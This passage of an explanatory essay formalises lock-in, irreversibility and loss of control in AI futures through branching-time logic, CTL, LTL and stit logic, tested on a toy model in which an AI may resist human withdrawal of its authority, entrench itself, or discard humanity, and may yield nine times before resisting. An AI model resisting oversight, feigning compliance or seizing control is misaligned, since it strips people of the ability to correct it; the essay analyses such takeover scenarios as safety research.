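# Formal definitions of lock-in and irreversibility in futures shaped by AI

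## What has to be defined, and a small model to test definitions on

Lock-in and irreversibility are terms for changes that last. Economists speak of lock-in when the users of a technology can no longer easily leave it, as with the QWERTY keyboard. People writing about advanced artificial intelligence use both terms to make a much larger claim, that decisions made in the coming years or decades could fix some features of civilisation for as long as it exists, or could leave humanity unable to change course. This matters because a society that cannot correct its mistakes has to get certain decisions right the first time, rather than experiment with AI and fix what goes wrong. Yet authors who agree that something could become permanent often mean different things by that.

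Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the boldest claim about how long lock-in could last. They argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, people could build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. The argument has three steps. First, digital storage with error correction could preserve a very detailed specification of values, even whole minds, without loss. Second, AI systems could do the work that institutions now delegate to people with wishes of their own, and the institution could restart an original copy of a system to check whether later copies have drifted. Third, an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could keep copies of itself in many places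 and suppress its rivals. They claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they are less certain of the second step than of the other two.

Other writers focus less on how long an arrangement lasts than on who can still change it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could gradually displace people from the economy, government and culture without any AI system seizing power, and that the resulting loss of human influence would be "global and permanent". A related term, loss of control, has entered law and policy. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), uses it to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared published definitions and found that they disagree on whether the loss must be irreversible.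 The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that it is. The phrase "no clear path" is also ambiguous. It could mean that no way back exists, that one exists but nobody has found it, or that somebody has found it and will not let others use it.

### Four ideas that come apart

Statements of this kind tend to conflate four ideas. A feature of the world may *persist*, meaning that it holds now and will continue to hold. A step may be *irreversible*, meaning that some condition could be reached before the step but not after it. An outcome may be *inevitable*, meaning that it will eventually happen whatever course events take. And a group may be *unable to prevent* an outcome, meaning that it has no plan guaranteed to prevent it whatever everyone else does.

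A state of society can persist even if people could change it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes rulers who keep shaping a society in the same way indefinitely, although they could change their views and the society with them. The essay counts such cases among the central ones that people have in mind when they speak of lock-in, and a definition based on whether anybody *could* leave the state would miss them. A change can also be irreversible without the new state lasting. Once the last heir of a dynasty has died, the dynasty is gone for good, but the republic that follows may fall within a year.

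The implication between the third and fourth ideas runs only one way. If an outcome happens on every possible course of events, then no group can prevent it. But a particular group may be unable to prevent an outcome that is not inevitable. For example, a hostage cannot prevent the captor from firing, but the shooting is not inevitable, because the captor can prevent it and may never fire. Much of the argument about AI concerns situations like this, in which humanity would survive at the discretion of something else.

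Irreversibility is also easily confused with a low probability of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show a collapse to be irreversible, just as a low estimated chance of survival is not extinction. The estimate expresses uncertainty about which course events will take, while irreversibility concerns which courses remain possible. The distinction matters a good deal when the chance of recovery is one in ten and somebody could raise it, though it may seem pedantic when the chance is one in a million.

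The four ideas also call for different remedies. If a bad arrangement persists only because its rulers like it, others can try to persuade them. If a step would destroy an option, the time to act is before the step. A group that cannot prevent an outcome can still bargain with those who can. This is a poor position, but better than if the outcome were inevitable.

### What a definition has to fix

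Suppose somebody says that the future is now locked in. Before anyone can judge the statement, its author has to supply four things.

One thing to define is the feature that gets locked in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and studies groups of people and AI systems that learn from one another. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) applies the term to the traits of a single AI model. Its signs of lock-in include answers that stay stable when users reword their prompts and refusals that resist the standard methods of steering. Neither kind of lock-in implies the other. For example, a population could settle permanently on a false belief even as new models replace the ones it consults. Forethought's 2023 paper mostly concerns a third feature, the values of powerful actors.

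A definition also needs a level of detail. If a society is described in enough detail, nothing about it persists, since its people, prices and laws change all the time, but if it is described coarsely enough, almost everything does. The 2025 essay from Forethought considers defining a locked-in state as one that persists with high probability "at some level of granularity", and shows that this level can be too coarse or too fine. A level that is too coarse counts cases that nobody would call lock-in, while one that is too fine leaves out a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because its condition differs from one year to the next.

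A definition also has to specify how long lock-in must last. "Permanent" could mean until the end of a civilisation, but Forethought also uses "lock-in" for a case where the values of the powerful stay fixed for a billion years and then change on contact with an alien civilisation. Its paper sets the threshold at millions of years. Evidence always covers a finite period. If an assessment measures whether a society has recovered by some date, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend reporting only non-recovery by that date. Calling the loss permanent requires a separate explanation of why the routes to recovery would stay closed.

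The hardest thing to define is whose powers count. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) calls a societal change practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources it has by the time the change has occurred. The paper also counts a change as irreversible if reversing it is possible but would be extremely harmful. People could in principle abolish electricity, for example, but many would die as hospitals and trade failed. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in through aspects of the future that are "almost impossible to change". Forethought declines to use this definition because it depends on which entities one considers and which options one thinks they have. For example, if designers build an AI system to disprefer a certain change, the system has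 the physical means to make the change but will not use them, and it is not obvious whether the change is "possible" for that system.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control, and a group can lose control of a minor matter while keeping control of the things it cares about most. The claim that "control was lost" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who lost control and at what level.

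### States, paths and strategies

All of these questions depend on what can happen next as well as on how things are now, so a definition of irreversibility has to describe both. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two societies may have suffered the same visible losses, but the losses may be temporary in one and permanent in the other because different possibilities for restoration remain.

Formal models use a few terms that chess can illustrate. A *state* describes the world at one time, at a chosen level of detail, like a position on the board together with whose turn it is. A *transition* takes the world from one state to the next, as a move does. A *path*, or history, is a complete course of events, like a whole game, except that a path may never end. The *choice structure* specifies who can do what in each state and what follows, as the rules of chess do.

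A *strategy* is a rule that tells an agent or a group what to do in each situation it may meet, including situations that never arise. It has to cover whatever the other side does, so a list of intended moves is not enough. It may also take account of the past as well as the present state. An *absorbing state* is a state that the world cannot leave once it enters. Checkmate is the nearest thing in chess, because no further move changes the position.

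### The four-state model

The model below is an illustration not taken from any of the works above. It has four states and two players, humanity and "the AI". In SUPERVISED, people oversee AI systems and can correct them. In DEPENDENT, AI systems run things that people rely on, and people can take back their authority only if the AI gives way. In ENTRENCHED, humanity is alive but has no move left that affects what happens. CATASTROPHE stands for extinction or an equally final loss.

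| State now | Humanity's choice | The AI's choice | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED | keep supervision | none | SUPERVISED |
| SUPERVISED | extend AI authority | none | DEPENDENT |
| DEPENDENT | withdraw | yield | SUPERVISED |
| DEPENDENT | continue | yield | DEPENDENT |
| DEPENDENT | withdraw or continue | resist | ENTRENCHED |
| ENTRENCHED | none | hold | ENTRENCHED |
| ENTRENCHED | none | release | SUPERVISED |
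| ENTRENCHED | none | discard humanity | CATASTROPHE |
| CATASTROPHE | none | none | CATASTROPHE |

Time advances in steps of unspecified length. In DEPENDENT, humanity and the AI choose at the same time, so humanity must decide whether to withdraw without knowing whether the AI will resist.

The simplest strategies depend only on the current state. Humanity has four (two choices in SUPERVISED times two in DEPENDENT) and the AI has six (two in DEPENDENT times three in ENTRENCHED), which gives 24 pairings. Starting from SUPERVISED, these produce six paths. In twelve pairings, humanity always keeps supervision and the world never leaves SUPERVISED. When humanity extends authority and the AI yields, the world alternates between SUPERVISED and DEPENDENT forever if humanity withdraws that authority, and settles in DEPENDENT otherwise. When the AI resists, the world reaches ENTRENCHED, then either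 stays there, returns to SUPERVISED and repeats the cycle, or moves to CATASTROPHE. Two of the 24 pairings end in catastrophe, but this fraction is not a probability because the model doesn't specify how likely each strategy is.

Strategies with memory produce infinitely many more paths. For example, an AI might yield nine times and resist the tenth. Through the first nine rounds, nobody watching could distinguish it from an AI that always yields.

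We can apply the four ideas to a world that has just arrived in ENTRENCHED. The AI's dominance persists if the AI holds for ever, but not if it releases its grip at the next step. In terms of the four states, the step from DEPENDENT was not irreversible, because the AI can still return the world to SUPERVISED, from which the world can reach every other state. Catastrophe is not inevitable either, because the AI may hold or release. But humanity cannot prevent it, because humanity has no choice to make in ENTRENCHED. So somebody who says "it is too late" in ENTRENCHED is right if they mean that humanity cannot prevent catastrophe, and wrong if they mean that the step was irreversible or that catastrophe is inevitable. If they mean that the AI's dominance will persist, whether they are right depends on what the AI goes on to do.

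These answers also depend on the items that a definition must fix. By the test of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, the arrival in ENTRENCHED is practically irreversible if only human groups count as "any motivated group", but reversible if the AI also counts as one and has the will to reverse it. The model's level of detail matters equally. A coarser model that merged DEPENDENT and ENTRENCHED into a single state, "AI has authority", would hide the difference between a humanity that may succeed in withdrawing authority and one that cannot try. A finer model could also cause problems. If the states recorded whether humanity had *ever* extended AI authority, the first extension would be irreversible by definition, because no later event could change the fact that it happened. Every action is irreversible in that sense, so a definition that relies on it cannot distinguish irreversible actions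 from reversible ones.

The model is for testing definitions, not forecasting, and it includes no dates or probabilities. It treats billions of people with conflicting aims as one player, and many AI systems owned by rival companies and states as another. The words "yield", "resist" and "discard" label moves and imply no motive. An engineer who designs a bridge to withstand the worst possible wind treats the wind as a player in the same sense. Whether real AI systems could ever bring about anything like ENTRENCHED is an empirical question that the table cannot answer. The table holds the facts constant, so if two definitions give different results for a state, the difference must come from the definitions.

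The tools for stating such definitions come from several fields, most of which developed them for other purposes. Philosophical logicians study how the past can be fixed while the future is open, and what it means for an agent to bring something about by choosing. Computer scientists use closely related logics to prove that a program never enters a forbidden state, and have extended them to several agents with competing strategies. Economists contribute models of technologies that win early and then stay, and a theory of the value of keeping an option open. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that social scientists in this tradition distinguish path dependence, in which past events channel later ones, from lock-in proper, in which a choice becomes hard to reverse. Control theory, which Chin and colleagues use along with cybernetics, studies feedback and the conditions under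 which a controller can keep a system within bounds. Work on existential risk, by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord among others, measures the stakes by how much of humanity's long-term potential a loss would permanently remove.

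## Lock-in and irreversibility in branching time

Branching time models the world as having a fixed past and an open future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), Saul Kripke sketched the idea in a letter to the philosopher Arthur Prior in September 1958. Prior developed it during the 1960s to study agency, free will and statements about the future, and computer scientists independently arrived at closely related logics. No published paper appears to define AI lock-in in any of these logics, so the definitions below are illustrations that apply their standard operators to it.

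### A tree of moments

A *moment* is a snapshot of the whole world at an instant. The model orders moments by a relation, "earlier than", which has to satisfy four conditions:

- No moment is earlier than itself.
- If a is earlier than b, and b is earlier than c, then a is earlier than c.
- For any two different moments, either one is earlier than the other or some third moment is earlier than both, so everything belongs to one tree.
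- If a and b are both earlier than c, then either a and b are the same moment or one is earlier than the other, so each moment has only one past.

The conditions in this list allow a moment to have several futures. A *history*, or path, is a chain of moments to which no more moments can be added. Many histories can pass through the same moment and separate afterwards.

A statement is *settled* at a moment if it is true on every history that runs through that moment. Suppose humanity extended AI authority last year. Every history through the present moment includes that extension, so the extension is settled. If humanity withdraws the authority next year on some of these histories but not on others, the withdrawal is not settled.

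What is settled changes as time passes. Prior complained that when philosophers hear that something could have happened, they too rarely ask "When was it possible?" The question is just as useful for claims about AI, since an outcome we could have avoided one year may be unavoidable by the next.

The four-state model is not yet a tree, because its state SUPERVISED can follow either DEPENDENT or ENTRENCHED, and a moment in a tree has only one possible past. Treating each visit to a state as a new moment unwinds the table into a tree. If the world starts in SUPERVISED, the tree has two moments after one step, five after two and thirteen after three. Of the thirteen, one is a CATASTROPHE and five are SUPERVISED, each with a different past. *On relating CTL to Datalog* explains that branching-time formulas apply either to infinite trees or to graphs that unwind into them. The calculations therefore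 need only the table.

Nobody can return to an earlier moment in a branching-time tree, so a useful definition of reversibility has to be about features of the world that can recur, such as human supervision.

### Two readings of "it will be"

Suppose somebody in SUPERVISED predicts that the AI will become entrenched. Prior distinguished two readings of such a prediction, which logicians call Peircean and Ockhamist after C. S. Peirce and William of Ockham.

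On the Peircean reading, the prediction is true only if every history through the present moment contains a later moment at which the AI is entrenched. In Prior's phrase, the event must already be "beyond stopping". In SUPERVISED the prediction is false, because on one history humanity keeps supervision forever. But the opposite prediction, that the AI will never become entrenched, is also false if it too must hold on every history. The Peircean reading therefore makes every forecast about an open question false, and it does not distinguish what will happen from what is bound to happen. Most logicians now reject it as an account of ordinary speech, though some still defend it.

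The Ockhamist reading evaluates the prediction relative to one history. The prediction is true on a history that goes from SUPERVISED through DEPENDENT to ENTRENCHED, and false on the history where supervision never ends. This preserves more of ordinary reasoning, but a forecaster is at a moment that belongs to many histories, and the Ockhamist rule does not select one. Richmond Thomason proposed calling a forecast true if it holds on all histories through the present moment, false if it holds on none, and neither true nor false otherwise. John MacFarlane added that the forecast's truth value can depend on when one assesses it. A prediction of entrenchment made in SUPERVISED would be neither true nor false when judged at the time, but true when judged later from ENTRENCHED.

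The two readings also differ about hindsight. Ockhamist logic accepts the principle that whatever is happening now was always going to happen. On this reading, a historian in ENTRENCHED could correctly say that the AI was always going to become entrenched. On the Peircean reading the historian would be wrong, because at SUPERVISED there was still a history in which the AI never became entrenched. Inferring "this was bound to happen" from "this was always going to happen" switches from the Ockhamist reading to the Peircean one.

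The sentence "the AI's dominance will be locked in" is more complicated, because lock-in is a claim about many histories. On the Ockhamist reading, the history in question contains a moment after which the dominance continues on every branch. On the Peircean reading, every history contains such a moment. The Ockhamist reading is weaker and is enough for a forecaster who expects lock-in, but someone arguing that lock-in will happen whatever anyone does needs the Peircean reading.

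### Computation tree logic and strict lock-in

Computation tree logic (CTL) is the computer scientists' counterpart of Peircean logic, and its extension CTL* corresponds to the Ockhamist version. CTL combines a choice of paths with a choice of times. The letter A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on some path from here", while G means "at every state along the path" and F means "at some state along the path". Pairing them gives the four operators AG, AF, EG and EF.

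| Formula | When it is true in a state |
|---|---|
| EF q | at least one path from the state reaches q |
| AF q | every path from the state reaches q |
| AG p | p holds at every state on every path |
| EG p | p holds at every state on at least one path |

In CTL, a path includes the present, so AF q is true in any state where q already holds. Gunter (2026) explains "eventually" as "at some point now or in the future", whereas Prior's future operators covered only later moments.

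With these operators one can define four strict notions. A feature p is *strictly locked in* if AG p is true, meaning that p holds now and at every point on every possible continuation. It is *eventually locked in* if AF AG p is true, meaning that every path reaches a state from which p can no longer be lost. It is *inevitable* if AF p is true, which is weaker than eventual lock-in because p may later stop holding. A condition q has *standing reversibility* if AG EF q is true, meaning that some path leads to q from every reachable state.

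Losing q for good turns out to be the same thing as locking in not-q:

not EF q = AG not-q

To prove this, suppose that EF q is false in some state. Then no path from that state reaches q, so q is false at every state on every such path, which is what AG not-q means. The same steps in reverse prove the converse. The Cambridge computer scientist Mike Gordon defines AG p as "not EF not-p" in his lecture slides, which shortens the proof to substituting not-q for p and cancelling the double negation.

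A step is irreversible with respect to q if it goes from a state where EF q is true to one where EF q is false. Such a step always locks something in, though perhaps less than people assume. In the earlier dynasty example, the death of the last heir locks in only the dynasty's absence.

The next table applies the definitions to the four-state model. "No move" means that humanity has no choice to make, which is true in ENTRENCHED and CATASTROPHE. "Without release" means that the transition by which the AI returns the world from ENTRENCHED to SUPERVISED has been deleted.

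| Claim | SUPERVISED | DEPENDENT | ENTRENCHED | CATASTROPHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision can return: EF SUPERVISED | yes | yes | yes (no without release) | no |
| Supervision can always return: AG EF SUPERVISED | no | no | no | no |
| Humanity has lost its moves for good: AG no move | no | no | no (yes without release) | yes |
| Catastrophe is inevitable: AF CATASTROPHE | no | no | no | yes |

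In ENTRENCHED, humanity's powerlessness is not locked in, because the AI could give up control. Removing that one transition would lock in the powerlessness. Even then, ENTRENCHED itself would not be locked in, because the world could still move to CATASTROPHE. Catastrophe would not be inevitable either, because the AI could keep humanity in ENTRENCHED forever. "Permanent loss of control" could mean any of these conditions, which differ greatly for the people living under the AI.

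AG EF SUPERVISED is false even in SUPERVISED, because a path leads from there to CATASTROPHE and no path leads back. Somebody in SUPERVISED who says "we can always go back" is therefore wrong, although they would be right about the present. Standing reversibility would hold in the three states other than CATASTROPHE if the transition from ENTRENCHED to CATASTROPHE were deleted. The guarantee would still be weak, because AG EF SUPERVISED requires only that a path back exists, and the AI might never take it. CTL cannot express whether humanity has the ability to bring about the return.

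The formulas also distinguish the two official definitions of loss of control mentioned earlier. The European Union's definition, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), concerns humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. EF control can be true or false under this definition. The International AI Safety Report's phrase "no clear path" comes close to not-EF control. Without the word "clear", it would mean exactly that, and the loss of control would be strictly locked in.

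Anyone who uses these formulas also has to choose q carefully. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents by what the person or organisation using them could afterwards restore or compensate for. In one of its examples, a saved copy lets a user undo an edit to a file, but restoring the old version can erase a colleague's later work. "The file has its old contents" is then still reachable, but "the file has its old contents and the colleague's work survives" may not be. Shutting down AI raises the same problem on a larger scale. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that practical intervention depends on whether people can interrupt the relevant components while essential functions continue. For a society, EF "AI is off" might remain true long after EF "AI is off and the water supply works" has become false.

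Some published work comes close to these patterns but does not apply them to lock-in. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists properties that one might verify in software built from AI agents. One of them, which has the form AG EF q, is that whatever has happened so far, the system can still reach a point where its host agent answers the user. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) encodes "will always be true in the future" in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, to analyse the law. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, discussed earlier, does define lock-in formally, but in a model of how beliefs change with evidence.

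*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) has a theorem on how humans could keep authority without proving that an AI system is always correct. One of its conditions is that the AI has no authority over any decision in a class of irreversible decisions. Applying the theorem requires knowing which decisions are in that class. One possible test, using EF, is whether a decision could take the world from a state where some valued q is reachable to one where it is not. By this test, even extending AI authority, humanity's most consequential move in the four-state model, is not irreversible, because supervision is still reachable from DEPENDENT. A rule that reserved only irreversible decisions for humans would therefore not cover it.

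### Why one scenario cannot establish irreversibility

Much writing about AI risk takes the form of a scenario, a single story of how events might unfold, which is one path in the terms used here. A possible path that ends in catastrophe shows that catastrophe is possible, and one that avoids catastrophe throughout shows that it is not inevitable. But a path on which supervision never returns does not show that supervision could not have returned.

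Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for describing programs, makes this limit precise. Each formula describes one path at a time, and a model satisfies a formula if the formula is true on all paths from the starting state. LTL has no operator for "there is some path", so it cannot express "a state satisfying P can always be reached". Gordon's slides give a short proof of this, which runs as follows with the labels of the four-state model in place of his.

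No LTL formula can express "supervision can always be reached". Two small worlds that both start in ENTRENCHED show why. In the first, the AI can hold, which keeps the world in ENTRENCHED, or release, which moves it to SUPERVISED forever. In the second, the AI can only hold, so the only path is ENTRENCHED forever. That path also exists in the first world, so any LTL formula that is true on all paths of the first world is true on all paths of the second. A formula that expressed the property would be true in the first world, and therefore also in the second, where supervision can never be reached.

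An observer who watches the AI hold for ten thousand steps may assign a lower probability to release, but still cannot tell which world this is. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes the same difficulty for robots that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings after a failure. An object that has fallen to the floor beyond the robot's workspace lies still, so each recorded state is identical to the one before. The same is true of an object resting harmlessly within reach, so a classifier that sees only the sequence of states cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper concludes that distinguishing them requires a simulator that tests which states the robot can reach.

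Nobody has such a simulator for civilisation, so the explanation of closed routes that Sienicki and Sienicki ask for has to cover exits not taken in the story. This explanation is hard to give, because people may overlook a real exit as easily as they may imagine one that doesn't exist.

LTL can express strict lock-in, because requiring "always p" on all paths amounts to AG p. Evidence from a single path, however, cannot support a claim about all paths. Standing reversibility can be expressed in CTL but not in LTL, even when LTL formulas are considered over all paths. Other properties can be expressed in LTL but not in CTL, so neither logic includes the other.

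One of Gordon's examples in LTL, "eventually the state becomes permanently Done", expresses a weaker form of eventual lock-in than AF AG p. Suppose a regime could face a revolt at any time, but only once. The revolt removes it from power for one step, after which it returns and stays for good. On every path the regime ends up permanently in power, either because the revolt never comes or because the regime has returned after it, so the LTL formula is true. But on the path where the revolt never comes, a revolt remains possible at every moment, so the regime is never locked in and AF AG p is false. Forethought's example of rulers who could change their society but never do has the same structure, so AF AG p also fails to capture it.

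### Which histories count

All these verdicts depend on which histories the model contains, and people may disagree about that for reasons unrelated to logic. *Logic for conditional strong historical necessity in branching time* (Ju, 2024) offers a way to represent such disagreements. In this logic, an agent accepts certain rules about how the world develops and treats some of them as indefeasible, meaning that no exception could count against them. The logic represents each rule as the set of histories that obey it. For that agent, something "must" be the case if it holds on every history that obeys all the indefeasible rules.

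Suppose one analyst thinks the rule that a dominant AI never gives up power has no exceptions, while another thinks it is only a strong tendency. The first discards every history containing a release and concludes that humanity's powerlessness in ENTRENCHED is locked in. The second keeps those histories and concludes that it is not locked in. They may agree about everything the AI has done so far. Deleting the release transition from the table has the same effect as accepting the first analyst's rule, so most of the argument for lock-in would have to be an argument for that rule.

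Whether a formula is true can also depend on which endless histories count. Without release, the only histories from ENTRENCHED that avoid catastrophe are those on which the AI holds for ever. One may feel that these histories should not count. Logicians can exclude them with a *bundle*, a set of admissible histories that must include at least one history through every moment. If the bundle omits every history on which the AI holds for ever, AF CATASTROPHE becomes true in ENTRENCHED, although no transition has changed.

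The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute about whether such selections are legitimate. Johan van Benthem thinks it reasonable to include only the histories relevant to one's purpose. Thomason, and separately Nuel Belnap and colleagues, object that bundles lead to contradictory assertions in certain scenarios. The result is odd in this case because the AI supposedly cannot hold for ever, even though at every step it can hold for one more.

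Probability gives a more natural reason to discount the endless history. If the AI had a one per cent chance of discarding humanity at each step and otherwise held, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand steps would be about one in 23,000, and of surviving for ever, zero. *REVERSAL-BENCH* uses "inevitably" in this sense when it claims that robots learning without resets end up trapped if they cannot completely avoid irreversible hazards. Such outcomes are still not inevitable in the strict sense of AF, because there is a possible path on which they never happen. This is a practical weakness of the strict definition and a reason to want a probabilistic one as well.

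### Branches that end

Most branching-time models assume that every history goes on for ever. Ju's models, for example, have a starting point but no end. De Florio, Frigerio and Mancini, in *Modeling Radical Indeterminacy in Branching Time Semantics*, drop this assumption and study trees in which some branches stop. They argue that time itself could end, because general relativity permits universes that collapse. Observations suggest that ours is nearly flat and won't collapse, but the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The paper bears on how a model should represent human extinction, although that is not its subject.

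In the four-state model, CATASTROPHE is an absorbing state. Time continues after it, and at every later moment it is true that humanity has no future. One could instead end the branch at the catastrophe. On Prior's reading, "always" covers only later moments, and a last moment has none, so every "always" statement is true there. "Humans will always flourish" and "humans will never flourish" are then both true. Every "sometime" statement is false, so it no longer holds that whatever will always be true will sometime be true.

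De Florio and colleagues find this strongly counterintuitive, so they require that an "always" statement be true only if there is at least one later moment. In one version of this repair, "always p" and "sometime p" are both false at a last moment. In the other, neither has a truth value there.

CTL avoids the strangest results because it counts the present as part of the future. If one extended it to branches that end, AG p would be true at a last moment exactly when p was true at that moment. But then any society that existed at the last moment would count as locked in, even if it had begun a minute earlier.

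De Florio and colleagues also consider trees in which any moment might be the last. Because there may be no tomorrow in such a tree, nothing about the future is settled, not even that two and two will make four tomorrow. The inevitability claim AF p would then be true only if p already held, and every argument that some AI outcome is inevitable would fail for a reason unrelated to AI. Their more moderate version allows only certain moments to be the last, so some claims about the future can still be settled.

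Extinction is better modeled as an absorbing state than as the end of a branch. Time would continue after people were gone, so "there will never be people again" should be true because no later moment contains people, rather than because there are no later moments.

### A computer-checked argument about risk

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020), in *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, show how an argument about long-term risk can depend on an assumption that nobody has stated. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check arguments about climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, which they took from a 2012 study by Gregor Betz and Sebastian Cacean. One argument is that our institutions may be incapable of controlling risky technologies over long periods. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller reconstruct it in three lines:

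1. It is possible that we lack the ability to control the risk.
2. If we lack that ability, a catastrophe is possible.
3. Therefore a catastrophe is possible.

The researchers added line 2, a premise that the original left implicit. The software found a countermodel to this valid-looking argument, meaning a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In basic modal logic, the logic of "possibly" and "necessarily", something can be possible from a possible situation without being possible from the current one. The proof succeeded once they assumed that possibility is *transitive*, so that whatever is possible from a possible situation is already possible.

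Possibility is transitive when "possible" means "reachable at some time", because two paths can be joined end to end, but it need not be when "possible" has a deadline. In the four-state model, the world can go from DEPENDENT to ENTRENCHED in one step and from ENTRENCHED to CATASTROPHE in another, but it cannot go from DEPENDENT to CATASTROPHE in one step. If each step takes ten years, then from DEPENDENT, entrenchment is possible within ten years and catastrophe would then be possible within ten more, but catastrophe is not possible within the first ten. Risk assessments that cover a fixed period can therefore wrongly conclude that an outcome is possible within that period when they chain several "could" claims together.

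Lock-in depends on the same assumption. If p is strictly locked in today, it should stay strictly locked in at every later moment, as it does in CTL. This can fail when the definition includes a deadline. For example, a regime that nobody can remove within the next ten years may be removable in the eleventh, so a year from now somebody may be able to remove it within ten years.

Another argument in the same case study is that irreversible interventions are wrong because they unacceptably narrow the options of future generations, and that climate engineering is wrong because it is irreversible. The software confirmed that this conclusion follows, given a further premise linking the wrongness of each intervention to that of deployment as a whole. But Fuenmayor and Benzmüller leave "irreversible" as an undefined predicate, so the proof would work with any other word in its place. They also formalise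 a reply, that cutting emissions is to some extent irreversible too. If cutting emissions is not wrong, then not all irreversible interventions are wrong. Defining irreversibility as the loss of a particular q would help with this dispute, because the two policies may close off different options, and critics of climate engineering could then specify which options they think future generations must keep.

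## Who could still prevent it: logics of choice and ability

Even from ENTRENCHED, some path avoids catastrophe, but humanity cannot influence whether the world takes it. Humanity is like passengers on a bus who know that one of the roads ahead avoids a cliff but cannot choose the route.

CTL cannot express this difference because its operators range over paths without specifying who selects them. Two other kinds of logic can express it. Stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", describes what an agent brings about through its current choice. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what a group could bring about over time. Philosophers developed stit logic and computer scientists developed ATL, neither with AI catastrophe in mind, so the applications to the four-state model below are illustrations.

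### Seeing to it that something happens

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed stit logic in the 1980s and later developed it in a book with Ming Xu. The logic adds agents' choices to the tree of moments and histories. At each moment, an agent's possible choices divide the histories through that moment into *cells*, and two histories are in the same cell if the agent makes the same choice in both. Choosing rules out the other cells but does not select a single history, because other agents are also choosing and later events are still open.

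An agent *sees to it that* p if p is true on every history in the cell the agent has chosen. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) describes this as exclusion, meaning that the agent's action rules out every history on which p is false.

In DEPENDENT, humanity and the AI each have two choices, and each combination leads to one next state:

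| | The AI yields | The AI resists |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity withdraws | SUPERVISED | ENTRENCHED |
| Humanity continues | DEPENDENT | ENTRENCHED |

Humanity's cells are the rows and the AI's cells are the columns. If the AI resists, it sees to it that the next state is ENTRENCHED, because both entries in that column are ENTRENCHED. If humanity withdraws and the AI yields, they together see to it that supervision returns. Neither does so alone, because humanity's row also contains histories on which the AI resists, and the AI's column also contains histories on which humanity continues. By withdrawing, humanity alone ensures only that the next state is not DEPENDENT, so it could still be ENTRENCHED.

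This basic definition has the odd consequence that every agent sees to it that two and two make four, because anything already settled is true throughout every cell. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) also defines a *deliberative* version that excludes such cases. An agent deliberatively sees to it that p if p is true throughout the chosen cell and was not already settled.

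The deliberative version makes precise the claim that humanity has no choice left. In ENTRENCHED, humanity has a single cell, which contains every history through that moment. Whatever is true throughout that cell is settled, so humanity deliberatively sees to nothing.

### The independence of agents

Stit logic assumes that agents choose independently, meaning that for every combination of choices open to them at a moment, there is a history on which they make those choices. If humanity can withdraw and the AI can resist at the same moment, then there is a history on which humanity withdraws and the AI resists.

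Two agents therefore cannot have choices at the same moment that ensure opposite outcomes. Suppose the AI had a choice that ensured p and humanity had one that ensured not-p. By independence, some history would contain both choices, and p would be both true and false on it. So while the AI has a choice that ensures entrenchment at the next step, humanity cannot have one that prevents it.

The independence assumption covers only simultaneous choices. One agent can still remove choices that another would have had later, as the AI does by moving the world to ENTRENCHED. Even simultaneous choices can fail to be independent if the modeller describes them carelessly. For example, two developers may each be able to buy the last shipment of chips, but they cannot both buy it. The modeller can fix this by describing the choices as bids rather than purchases. Copies of an AI system are a harder case.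 If two copies are deterministic and receive the same input, no history has one yielding and the other resisting. Treating them as independent agents would add impossible histories to the model, so the modeller should count them as one agent.

Stit logic also assumes that nobody can choose now between histories that share the next moment. Suppose humanity extends AI authority today and promises to withdraw it tomorrow. The histories in which humanity keeps its promise and those in which it does not all pass through the same DEPENDENT moment, so humanity cannot choose between them by promising. It will have to make that choice in DEPENDENT, where the AI may resist.

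### From doing to being able

An agent can have a power without using it. Rong and Ding express power as "it is possible that the agent sees to it that p holds next", where "possible" means true on some history through the present moment. In DEPENDENT, the AI has the power to bring about ENTRENCHED even on histories where it yields. Humanity lacks the power to bring about SUPERVISED, even on histories where it withdraws and supervision returns.

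Rong and Ding write about law. Someone offered a phone at a stated price has the power, by accepting, to create a duty to pay and a duty to hand over the phone. But Rong and Ding acknowledge a difficulty that the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld had already raised, which is that a legal power is not the same as the physical ability to exercise it. They suggest representing a legal power instead by a conditional, which says that if the agent performs a certain act, a certain legal consequence always follows.

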